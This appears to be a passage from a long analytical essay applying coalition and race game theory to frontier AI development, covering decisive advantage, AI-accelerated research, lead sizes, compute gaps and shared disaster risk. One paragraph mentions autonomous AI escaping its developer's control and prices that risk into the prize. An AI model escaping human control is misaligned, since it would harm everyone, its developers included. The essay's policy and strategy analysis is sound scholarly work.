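The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. If the transition takes weeks and the lead is several months, the leader finishes before anyone else starts. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it together.

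In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe and then criticize the argument that a lead in AGI would let the leader dominate its rivals. On this argument, AGI, meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field, could automate most or all labor. Large numbers of such systems would speed up technological progress and economic growth, and the resulting advantage would lead to military superiority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecast has reportedly influenced US policy circles, wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage".

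Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, bases a policy on a similar premise in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As Bauschard (2026) recounts in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects could pull ahead and be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies". On this view, a three-month lead allows a delay of at most three months. Amodei mainly describes the danger of losing, which in the model is a weaker reason to refuse a full pool than the hope of winning. But it is a strong reason to refuse a pool whose terms China might not keep.

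The newest argument for a decisive advantage comes from AI's growing role in AI research. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on an internal capabilities index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

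In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling would imply for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. Capability depends on both training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve by more than double for the total to double. If each had supplied half of earlier progress, for example, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
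2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labor speeds up, labor must speed up by the square of this figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labor. Cotra's rough estimate is now ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic staff informally report.

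If more capable models then speed up research further, progress could compound. On Cotra's naive extrapolation, superintelligence would arrive within a year, which is the short transition that Bostrom's argument requires.

But one developer can pull away only if its rivals don't speed up as well. If a leader doubled its pace for a year while a follower kept to the old pace, the follower would need another year to reach the position the leader held at the end of that year. If both doubled their pace, neither would gain such a lead. METR studied only one company, and its estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

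### Why a lead might not be decisive

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that very advanced AI might dominate today's AI, but doubt that any single step forward would be decisive. In their example, an AI at capability level 30 might be able to overpower rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29. A decisive advantage would then require a large lead, which is hard to get if each advance takes more resources than the last and followers can learn from the leader.

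Followers can also copy a leader through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one. They can collect those outputs through ordinary paid access. A state could steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would withstand the best-resourced state attackers. They think companies are very unlikely to be able to reach level four or five within a few months. A state that saw a rival about to win could also sabotage or bomb the rival's data centers.

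In the model, theft lowers q because a pair could no longer be sure of shutting out the third developer. Sabotage lowers both q and W. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the size of future leads an open question, because AI that finds better training algorithms could keep producing fast gains even when extra compute and data bring diminishing returns.

Supporters of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma between two players, each of whom does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum disagree, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the likely winner and makes rivals more likely to race. Even if the supporters are right about the payoffs, two players able to sign a binding agreement to stop could divide the gains stably. With three players, there may be no stable division, because two of them can sign a binding agreement against the third.

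Bauschard asks what a country would be leading in. The United States could have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and a country still has to build and supply AI-driven drones. A high benchmark score matters militarily only if it gives one side a capability that the other cannot counter and that outlasts the next model release.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects. In their medical example, clinical trials still take years even if AI finds drugs much faster, unless regulators and researchers find quicker ways to test them. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues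 that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. If a military takes two years to put a new model to use, a three-month lead in models is unlikely to give it a decisive advantage.

Kapoor and colleagues also question the feedback argument, because most tests of AI's ability to do AI research use tasks with answers that are easy to check. They see a growing gap between performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. In their own first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. This is a fair objection to extrapolating far from METR's estimate, which also concerns well-specified tasks, but a weaker one to the estimate itself, because a company can gain a lot by automating the checkable parts of research. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously and plan to repeat their tests with newer models.

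The winner might also fail to control the AI it has built. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns of autonomous AI escaping human control but assumes, when discussing China, that the same systems would obey the state that owns them. If the winner keeps control with probability c, the prize is worth cW in expectation. With W = 120 and an even chance of keeping control, the highest tolerable p rises from 2.4 to 4.8 percent. That limit is still low, but the calculation leaves out the harm an uncontrolled system could do to everyone, which gives all the developers a reason to be careful.

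### How large are the leads?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give one measure of how quickly others catch up. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached each one's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag had been 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B at its release and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, so there is no clear trend across these models.

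The lag on any single day is somewhat arbitrary. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day afterward only because no better open model had replaced it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says the gap "resets every release cycle". It puts the average lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete. Over the period Mozilla studied, that length doubled faster for open models (every 3.9 months) than for closed ones (every 5.5 months), the opposite of what we would expect if closed models were pulling away.

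The lag is longer in hacking, which is closer to the kind of ability that might disable a rival. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

The leading companies are closer still to one another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied with another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1. By November 11, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) had reported in a later issue that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record.

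All these comparisons are good evidence that rivals soon match the models companies sell, but they cover only released models. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the recent acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only once its internal models are included. A company that kept its best system for its own research could therefore be much further ahead than a public ranking indicates.

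The gap between the United States and China is far wider in computing power. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power one of China's largest AI data centers can use, then combined this with chip sales. They estimate its computing capacity at 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center, and they expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

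National figures, which are a better measure of a country than one site, point the same way. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, and think it unlikely to catch up by 2030. The gap in data center power is smaller. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, put China's capacity at over 24 gigawatts and that of the United States at 56, and note that published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15. But power capacity only shows how much hardware a country could run, and Huawei's chips do less computing per unit of power.

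A sevenfold gap in compute has coincided with a gap of about three months in released models. Copying or diminishing returns to compute could explain this, and either would make a decisive lead harder to get. But compute may matter more once AI does most of the research, because a developer with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments. If so, the small gap in models is weaker evidence about the next few years than about the last few.

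Small leads can make pooling easier or harder. Among the top companies, they make a decisive outcome less likely, which lowers p, but they also make the companies interchangeable, so any two might well beat the third. Between states, if compute alone decided the outcome, the United States would be like the developer that can win by itself, and the prize would not empty the core. But this assumes that the United States is one player, although competing companies own most of its chips. The agreement would also give the leader the whole prize, and a state left with nothing might prefer sabotage.

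### When the belief is false

In the model, p is what the developers believe, so the belief empties the core whether or not it is true. If A and B leave the pool to win a prize that never appears, the three developers earn 9 in total, a quarter less than the 12 they would have earned by pooling.

Only two of the three need to hold the belief to prevent pooling. Suppose A and B put the chance of a decisive outcome at p, and C puts it at zero. C will give up its claim to the prize in return for more of the ordinary payoff, which leaves A and B to share the prize. But A can then offer C a larger ordinary payoff to leave with A, since A would no longer have to share the prize with B. B can make C the same offer. Preventing both deals requires (1 − p) ≥ pW/3, the same condition as when all three hold the belief.

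If A is the only believer, the core is never empty, because the pool can give A the entire claim to the prize, which the others think is worthless, and split the ordinary payoffs equally. Persuading one of two believers to drop the belief entirely would therefore restore stability, but making both somewhat less confident might not. A developer convinced by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum might still put the chance of a decisive advantage at 5 percent. The core would then be empty for any W above 57, which is less than five times what the pool ordinarily earns. Arguments that winning is worth less than people think, or that a pair could not keep the winnings from the third, may do more for stability than arguments that a decisive outcome is unlikely.

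Between states, the belief can lead to war as well as prevent pooling. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that a state that merely believes AGI would be decisive has an incentive to start a war to stop a rival from getting it, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it for domination. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it thought American companies were close to AGI. A large American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act.

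A false belief of this kind is hard to correct because the prize always lies in the future, so another year without it proves little. The competitors also hold the best evidence about how close the prize is. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Rivals deciding whether to pool with Anthropic therefore have to estimate p without that evidence.

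## Do more rivals make cooperation easier or harder?

Most of the examples so far have three developers, but an AI race could have two serious competitors or ten. When players care about their lead, each additional rival makes a deal between two of them more attractive, but also makes breaking away from a pool that includes everyone more attractive. Scholars of international relations worked out the first effect in a long debate about *relative gains*, meaning how much a state gains compared with others.

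### The relative-gains debate

International relations scholars call the world of states anarchic because no higher authority can enforce the promises states make. Liberal institutionalists argued in the 1980s that institutions could still help states cooperate. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that the institutionalists had misunderstood why anarchy makes cooperation hard. As Lieshout (1992) recounts in *Neo-institutional realism*, Grieco saw states as "defensive positionalists", whose main aim is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities. Such a state will turn down a deal that would bring it large absolute gains if it expects its partner to gain more.

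In Grieco's formula, a state that gains V while its partner gains W values the deal at V − k(W − V), where k is always above zero, even among allies. For two states, this is equivalent to the β model with β = k/(1 + k). At k = 1, β is 1/2, and β approaches 1 only as k grows without limit.

Lieshout points out that the formula allows deals that Grieco's verbal rule forbids. If one state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the first state values the deal at 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5 and accepts it. Lieshout sees this as a flaw in the formula, but the flaw could equally be in the rule, which fits only states that would give up any gain to avoid falling slightly behind. He also objects that Grieco ignores what happens without a deal. A state that expects a common enemy to destroy it will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does.

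A third state can make a deal easier even if it threatens nobody. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but has much less effect when there are more. The β model shows why. Suppose two of n players make a deal that brings each of them g and leaves everyone else unaffected. Each gains g, and its rivals' average payoff rises by g/(n − 1), so each values the deal at

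g × (1 − β/(n − 1)).

With two players and β = 1, the deal is worth nothing to either. With three players it is worth g/2 to each partner, and with ten it is worth 8g/9, because each partner is only one of the other's nine rivals.

Additional rivals also make unequal deals acceptable. A player agrees as long as its partner gains less than (n − 1)/β times as much as it does. At β = 1, one player in a two-player race will reject any unequal deal, but a player in a ten-player race would agree even if its partner gained eight times as much. In Lieshout's example, the partner gains 2.4 times as much, so at β = 1 the deal fails with two or three players and succeeds with four.

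Snidal accepted that relative gains are a good reason to treat a two-state world as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. A state that cares only about absolute gains has no reason to cheat a cooperating partner, since 4 is more than 3. But cheating also lowers the partner's payoff from 4 to 1, so cheating becomes worthwhile once β exceeds 1/3, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With a third state as a bystander, β must exceed 2/3, and with a fourth it must exceed 1.

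In the same example, a β below 1/3 changes nothing. If the game is already a prisoner's dilemma, however, any concern for position increases the temptation to cheat. This fits Snidal's finding that relative gains matter much less when the absolute payoffs do not form a prisoner's dilemma.

### Which rivals count?

The formula gives every rival equal weight, which real states presumably do not. If a player puts a share q of the weight on its partner, it values the deal at g(1 − βq). Suppose the United States put 90 percent of the weight on China and 1 percent on some ally. At β = 1, it would value a deal with China at only 0.1g and the same deal with the ally at 0.99g. Having nearly two hundred other states in the world would hardly help the two leaders agree, but it would help each form an allied bloc. Snidal allows for something like this when he says that relative gains may still affect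 the pattern of cooperation if a few states are the most central.

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, is more optimistic about a world of several great powers. Liberman argues that when alliances shift easily, a state is unlikely to make itself safer by cutting trade with a rival. Unequal gains from trade are also likely to be low among the countries that threaten each other most, and economic conflict can make a threat worse. The first point depends on states having other partners, so it would give little reason for optimism about a race in which only two states have enough computing power to compete.

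### When a gain can become force

In an article published the same year as Snidal's, Robert Powell explained the fear of relative gains without assuming that states value their position for its own sake. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) praises the article for its simple framework and mentions how economists study firms under perfect competition and monopoly. Economists assume that firms in both markets want profit and attribute the differences in their behavior to the market. Powell likewise assumed that states want absolute gains, and asked whether a partner could later use its larger gain militarily.

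Suppose A and B start with 10 units of resources each, and a deal would give A 2 more and B 4 more. If they go to war, the stronger side takes everything but loses c units in the fighting. After the deal, B would have 14 and A would have 12, so B could attack and finish with 26 − c. If c is below 12, B attacks and A loses everything. A therefore refuses the deal, although it cares only about its own resources. If c is above 12, A accepts, even though B gains twice as much. Even when c is below 12, the two could agree to gain 3 each, because neither would then be stronger.

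On this account, β reflects the states' situation as much as their attitudes. The same two states could behave as if β were high when discussing research on hacking and low when discussing weather forecasting. How much a state would lose by using force matters too, so anything that makes an attack less worthwhile would also make unequal deals easier to accept.

Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist arguments, and that Powell's model was constructive but left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains. Snidal responded with another proof that the effect shrinks as the number of states grows, without the assumptions Grieco disputed. Powell defended trying different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them.

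Mosher's *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003) challenges two other assumptions. He argues that states compare percentage gains, not absolute ones, and that new states now arise when an existing state breaks up. With these changes, he finds that concern for relative gains can still inhibit cooperation under many conditions as the number of states rises.

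If two states of size 100 care only about relative percentage gains, a deal that brings each of them 10 is worth nothing to either, because both gain 10 percent. Suppose one of them then splits into two states of size 50, and the intact state considers the same deal with one of the halves. Its partner would gain 20 percent and the other half nothing, so its rivals would gain 10 percent on average. The intact state would also gain 10 percent, so the deal would still be worth nothing to it. Splitting the rival into a larger number of equal pieces would not help, because the partner's percentage gain grows in proportion to the number of rivals, which keeps their average gain at 10 percent.

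If the third state were instead a newcomer of size 100, its rivals would gain only 5 percent on average, and the intact state would be 5 percentage points ahead. So if AI developers compare themselves in percentage terms, a new company with its own resources would make deals among the others easier than a spin-off from an existing rival would.

### The effect on a pool of everyone

The crowd that makes a partner's gain less important makes the outsiders' losses more important. In the running example, each developer earns 4 in the full pool, 3.5 in a breakaway pair and 2 if left out. Keeping these payoffs per head and adding players gives

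β* = (n − 1)/(4n − 7),

from the threshold formula for equal players. The table compares this limit with the value of a separate deal between two players.

| Number of players | Value of a two-player deal at β = 1 | Highest β at which no pair leaves the full pool |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50g | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.67g | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.75g | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.89g | 0.27 |
| Very many | g | 0.25 |

When two members leave a pool of three together, each leaver's partner is one of its two rivals and still earns 3.5. In a pool of ten, the partner is one of nine rivals, and the other eight all fall from 4 to 2. Each leaver gives up no more than it would in the pool of three, but its rivals' average payoff falls by 1.83 instead of 1.25.

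This assumes that two players can do as much damage to each of eight outsiders as to one, which is doubtful. If the eight earned about 2.7 each after the pair left, the limit would return to 0.4. If they kept pooling and earned 3.5 each, no pair would leave at any β below 1. Additional rivals therefore threaten the full pool mainly when the remaining players would stop pooling after a pair left, perhaps because the pair had supplied something that everyone needed.

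A larger pool also allows larger breakaway groups. Nine members of a pool of ten could expel the tenth and lose almost nothing, though they would harm only one rival. If each of the nine earned 3.9 and the excluded player earned 2, they would want to expel it once β exceeded about 0.32. Lieshout also mentions that members of a large group may not notice when one of them fails to do its part.

### How many partners does a winner need?

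The political scientist William Riker predicted how large the group that breaks away would be. His 1962 *size principle*, as Damiani (2026) recounts in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*, states that in zero-sum games with side payments, rational players and perfect information, only *minimum winning coalitions* form, meaning coalitions just large enough to win. Adding an unnecessary partner would leave fewer losers to take from and split the winnings among more members.

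One of Riker's cases was the presidential election that the House of Representatives decided in 1825, with one vote for each of the 24 states. By Riker's count, John Quincy Adams eventually had nine states, Andrew Jackson had seven, and William Crawford and Henry Clay could deliver four each. An alliance with either Crawford or Clay would give Adams the 13 votes he needed. He chose Clay, won the presidency and made Clay Secretary of State.

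The political scientist Robert Butterworth disputed the size principle with a five-player zero-sum game in which any three players can win. Damiani describes the game in *The Development of Positive Political Theory*.

| Winning coalition | Total gain | Each winner gets | Each loser gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0 | 0 | no loser |
| Four | 20 | 5 | −20 |
| Three | 30 | 10 | −15 |

Three members of a four-player coalition would each gain 5 by expelling the fourth. But the fourth would lose 20, so it could offer each of them 6 to let it stay. They would then get 11 each, and it would get −13, which is better than the −15 it would get if expelled. Riker replied that three players cannot get 33 between them under rules that give a three-player coalition only 30.

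Shepsle, in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, tied the argument to formal solutions of the game. As Damiani explains, Shepsle found that coalitions of three, four or five could all support outcomes in von Neumann and Morgenstern's stable set. He concluded that forces push a winning coalition toward the minimum size but nothing keeps it there. For example, if A, B and C have won and get 10 each, D and E can offer C 12 to change sides. D and E then get 9 each instead of losing 15.

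Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith later proved a version of the principle by requiring that no group *inside* the winning coalition could do better on its own. A coalition of three passes this test, but a coalition of four fails because it has only 20 to share and any three of its members could win 30. Offers from the losers don't count, so the test can give a definite answer even when the core is empty. In an AI race, it would predict an alliance's size but not how long it lasts.

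The prediction also assumes that everyone knows how much is enough to win. Riker gave an example of 101 voters in which two blocs of 48 compete for five independents, and each bloc needs three of them to win. If neither bloc can see which offers the independents have accepted, it is safer to make offers to four or five than to only three. The less players know, the larger the coalitions they should try to build. Nobody knows how much computing power or talent would be enough to win an AI race, so developers might recruit more partners than they needed, even if they wanted to share the prize with as few as possible.

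### Survival without a core

Riker could find no general equilibrium in his model of how coalitions form and change, and worried that the political societies it described must be unstable. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, reached a different conclusion by modeling states as players in a *noncooperative* game. No outside power enforces agreements in such a game, so states keep only the promises that remain in their interest. Wagner found that constant-sum systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable, and that a system of three is in one sense the most stable. *Balance of Power and System Stability* explains that Wagner calls a system stable if every state in it can ensure its own survival.

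For example, suppose A, B and C hold 40, 35 and 25 percent of all resources, and a state with more than half can conquer the rest. A and B attack C and begin to absorb its resources. Once A has taken more than 10 of C's 25 percentage points, it will hold more than half and be able to conquer B. B must therefore turn against A before that happens, and C survives. Wagner considers this an important protection for weak states, because their attackers cannot trust one another to divide the spoils. He suggests that the conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany may be an example.

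Now suppose A and B can make a binding agreement that gives A 10 of C's resources and B the other 15. C would be eliminated, and A and B would each have exactly half of the resources, so neither could conquer the other. Wagner therefore finds that the system may become less stable when states are better able to make binding agreements. In his view, Riker's argument went wrong by implicitly assuming that coalitions can enforce their agreements, not by assuming a zero-sum game or leaving out repeated play.

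C might also save itself by giving 10 to A. A would then hold exactly half and have less reason to continue the attack, and C would keep 15. Emerson Niou and Robert Powell each pointed this out to Wagner, who answered that it works only if B has no chance to make a counter-offer before the transfer is complete.

After such a payment, all three states still exist but C is poorer. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) distinguish two kinds of stability. A system has *system stability* if no state risks losing its sovereignty, and *resource stability* if the distribution of wealth and power changes only because some economies grow faster than others. The payment preserves system stability but violates resource stability.

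In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990), Niou and Ordeshook describe a world without outside enforcement in which a balance of power protects every state's sovereignty, even though each state tries to maximize its resources. They compare this world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. The result shows that such a balance is possible, but not that real states are usually in one. The published version, *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, also examines when collective security would protect every state.

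These results are compatible with the theorem that an essential constant-sum game has an empty core. Any two of the three states in the example hold more than half of all resources, so if agreements were binding, the three would be playing the three-player majority game. However the states divided the resources, some pair could agree to take more. In Wagner's analysis, the pair often would not keep that agreement, so all three states can survive even though the core is empty. The three players in Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin's model of political purges stayed together for a similar reason.

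Three AI developers that care only about their lead over one another could stay in the race for years without a stable way to pool their efforts, and so miss the benefits of pooling. Better enforcement of agreements could make those benefits available, but it would also help any two developers commit to shutting out the third.

The protection that Wagner describes also takes time. In his model, how much a victim keeps depends on how fast its attackers absorb its resources compared with how fast the other states can redirect their own. B can rescue C, and itself, only if it notices in time that A is about to pass the halfway mark. If an AI lead could become decisive within weeks, especially inside a company that kept its best models private, rivals might not have time to change sides.

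## Does a shared risk of disaster restore the incentive to cooperate?

In the majority game, the third developer loses whatever a breakaway pair gains. But an accident with advanced AI could hurt all three developers, including the two that caused it. If pooling would make such an accident less likely, a breakaway lowers the total payoff, so the game is no longer constant-sum.

Suppose each developer loses an expected amount d unless all three pool. In the earlier gamble, where a decisive outcome has probability p and yields a prize W, a pair now expects pW + 7(1 − p) − 2d. The full pool still expects pW + 12(1 − p). The core is non-empty if

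pW + 12(1 − p) ≥ 1.5 × [pW + 7(1 − p) − 2d],

which simplifies to

(1 − p) + 2d ≥ pW/3.

A d of 1 raises the highest tolerable p from 20 to 60 percent when W = 12, but only from 2.4 to 7.3 percent when W = 120. Once d reaches W/6, the core is non-empty at every p, because a pair that leaves gives up a third of the prize, which is enough to stabilize the majority game.

The term d equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by the amount by which full pooling lowers the disaster's probability, so d is smaller than the full loss. If each developer would lose 100 in a disaster and pooling would cut its probability from 3 to 2 percent, d is 1. If pooling would not change the probability, d is zero, however large the loss. If every pair thought it would be safer without the third developer, perhaps because the third might leak models, d would be negative. The core would be empty even with no decisive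 prize if d were below −0.5.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates how much the number of participants could matter. In its scenario, three labs that race face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, an assumption Gan takes from another scenario. If all three observe a common limit on the share of computing power each devotes to making its models more capable, the chance falls to 6 percent. If only one lab observes the limit, the other two slow down somewhat but the chance is still 57 percent, so two labs that left the agreement would raise their own risk by about 51 percentage points. When Gan assumes 25 percent instead of 75, the common limit lowers the risk to about 4 percent, so there is much less to gain from keeping everyone in.

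### Cutting corners to win

Most formal models of AI races leave out coalitions and are used to study whether rivals acting separately would take precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early example. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

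A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 in a disaster, where e is the teams' *enmity*. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e, but only if the AI works, so the expected benefit is ε × se/μ. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. The two are equal at

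s = μ/(en),

or the teams choose complete safety if μ is at least en. More enmity and more teams therefore make a disaster more likely, while a larger μ makes it less likely because cutting corners gains less ground on a capable rival.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make the race more dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners to compensate. If all capabilities are public, the leader gives up as much safety as it needs to keep the second team from overtaking it, so a close race is the most dangerous. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

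| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Public information can be safer than private information. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, the probability of disaster is 67 percent when all capabilities are public and 78 percent when they are private. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compared the same three cases and found public information safer than private information unless a small lead is very likely to decide the race. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but sharply reduce safety when they learn they are close.

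Later work mostly supports the finding that more teams make the race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed stock of resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, all of them race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four, partly because each lab counts only its own share of the harm its speed may cause. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when capabilities are private and μ is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

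*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the problem. Two states gradually learn about a dangerous technology, and in each period they can deploy it or wait until they understand it better. A state can also deploy a weaker version than its knowledge allows, which is safer but less likely to win. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e below 1, so both states would rather lose than have a disaster.

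In the safest equilibrium of this model, greater enmity never lowers the risk of disaster, but safer technology can raise it. In an example with e = 0.3 and one state behind, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Above 17 percent the state that is behind waits, and above 20 percent the leader waits too. Safety research that reduced the chance from 21 to 16 percent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

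Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race is sometimes safer than an unequal one. When enmity is high, a state that is behind but has a reasonable chance of winning will gamble on a technology it barely understands. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. A state that is far behind gives up, which is also fairly safe.

### Racing and pacing

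The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety levels once and cannot respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speeds at any time, choosing any value from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents what safety research and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either firm passes it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The *hazard*, or chance of disaster per unit of time, depends on how far the more advanced firm is above the threshold.

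Each firm's profit is

exp(a × own capability − b × rival's capability),

with a larger than b and both positive. If both firms advance equally, both profits grow at a rate proportional to a − b. The game is therefore not constant-sum even before the disaster comes in. The ratio b/a plays a similar role to the relative-position weight β, and requiring a to exceed b is like requiring β to be below 1.

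Suppose the firms all start at the threshold. They can *pace*, advancing at speed g without risk, or race at full speed. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the threshold, there are three regions.

| Hazard | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Only racing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Only pacing |

The lower limit comes from comparing the outcome when both firms race with the outcome when both pace. Racing adds 1 − g to their speed, so both profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b). If the hazard is smaller than this, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together. In that case no promise to pace would hold, because a firm that races alone faces the same risk as when both race and earns at least as much.

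The upper limit concerns a firm whose rival always races. If the firm is ahead and slows to the threshold's speed for a moment, it avoids the hazard but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)a. When the hazard exceeds this amount, the firm does better by slowing down even if the rival does not reciprocate, so both firms racing is no longer an equilibrium.

Between the limits, both firms would be better off pacing but may be stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which a firm with a small lead gets 0.3448, relative to its initial profit, by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down alone until its rival catches up. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the rival will also pace once it has caught up.

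Faster safety progress lowers both limits, because racing then brings less extra growth. With a = 2 and b = 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1 when safety advances at half of full speed, and 0.1 and 0.2 when it advances at nine tenths of full speed. At a hazard of 0.3, only racing is an equilibrium in the first case, and only pacing is in the second. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances at almost full speed.

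Patience also favors pacing if the hazard rises with distance, because patient firms give more weight to the dangerous later stages of a race. Patience makes no difference if the hazard is constant. Firms that start far above the threshold may keep racing even in the equilibrium that supports pacing, because they would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

In this model, greater rivalry reduces the hazard needed to sustain pacing, and the lower limit falls to zero as b approaches a. The firms have less to gain from racing together, and the threat of a joint race deters each firm from racing while the other paces. In the pooling example, by contrast, a higher β empties the core.

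Fudenberg and Koh's result does not address that problem, because their game has only two firms, so no pair can break away and leave another firm out. If a third firm joined, two firms that were pacing might agree to share their research and race against it. Shared risk would make this less attractive, but whether it would deter them depends on d, W and the pair's chance of winning.

### What rivals can see

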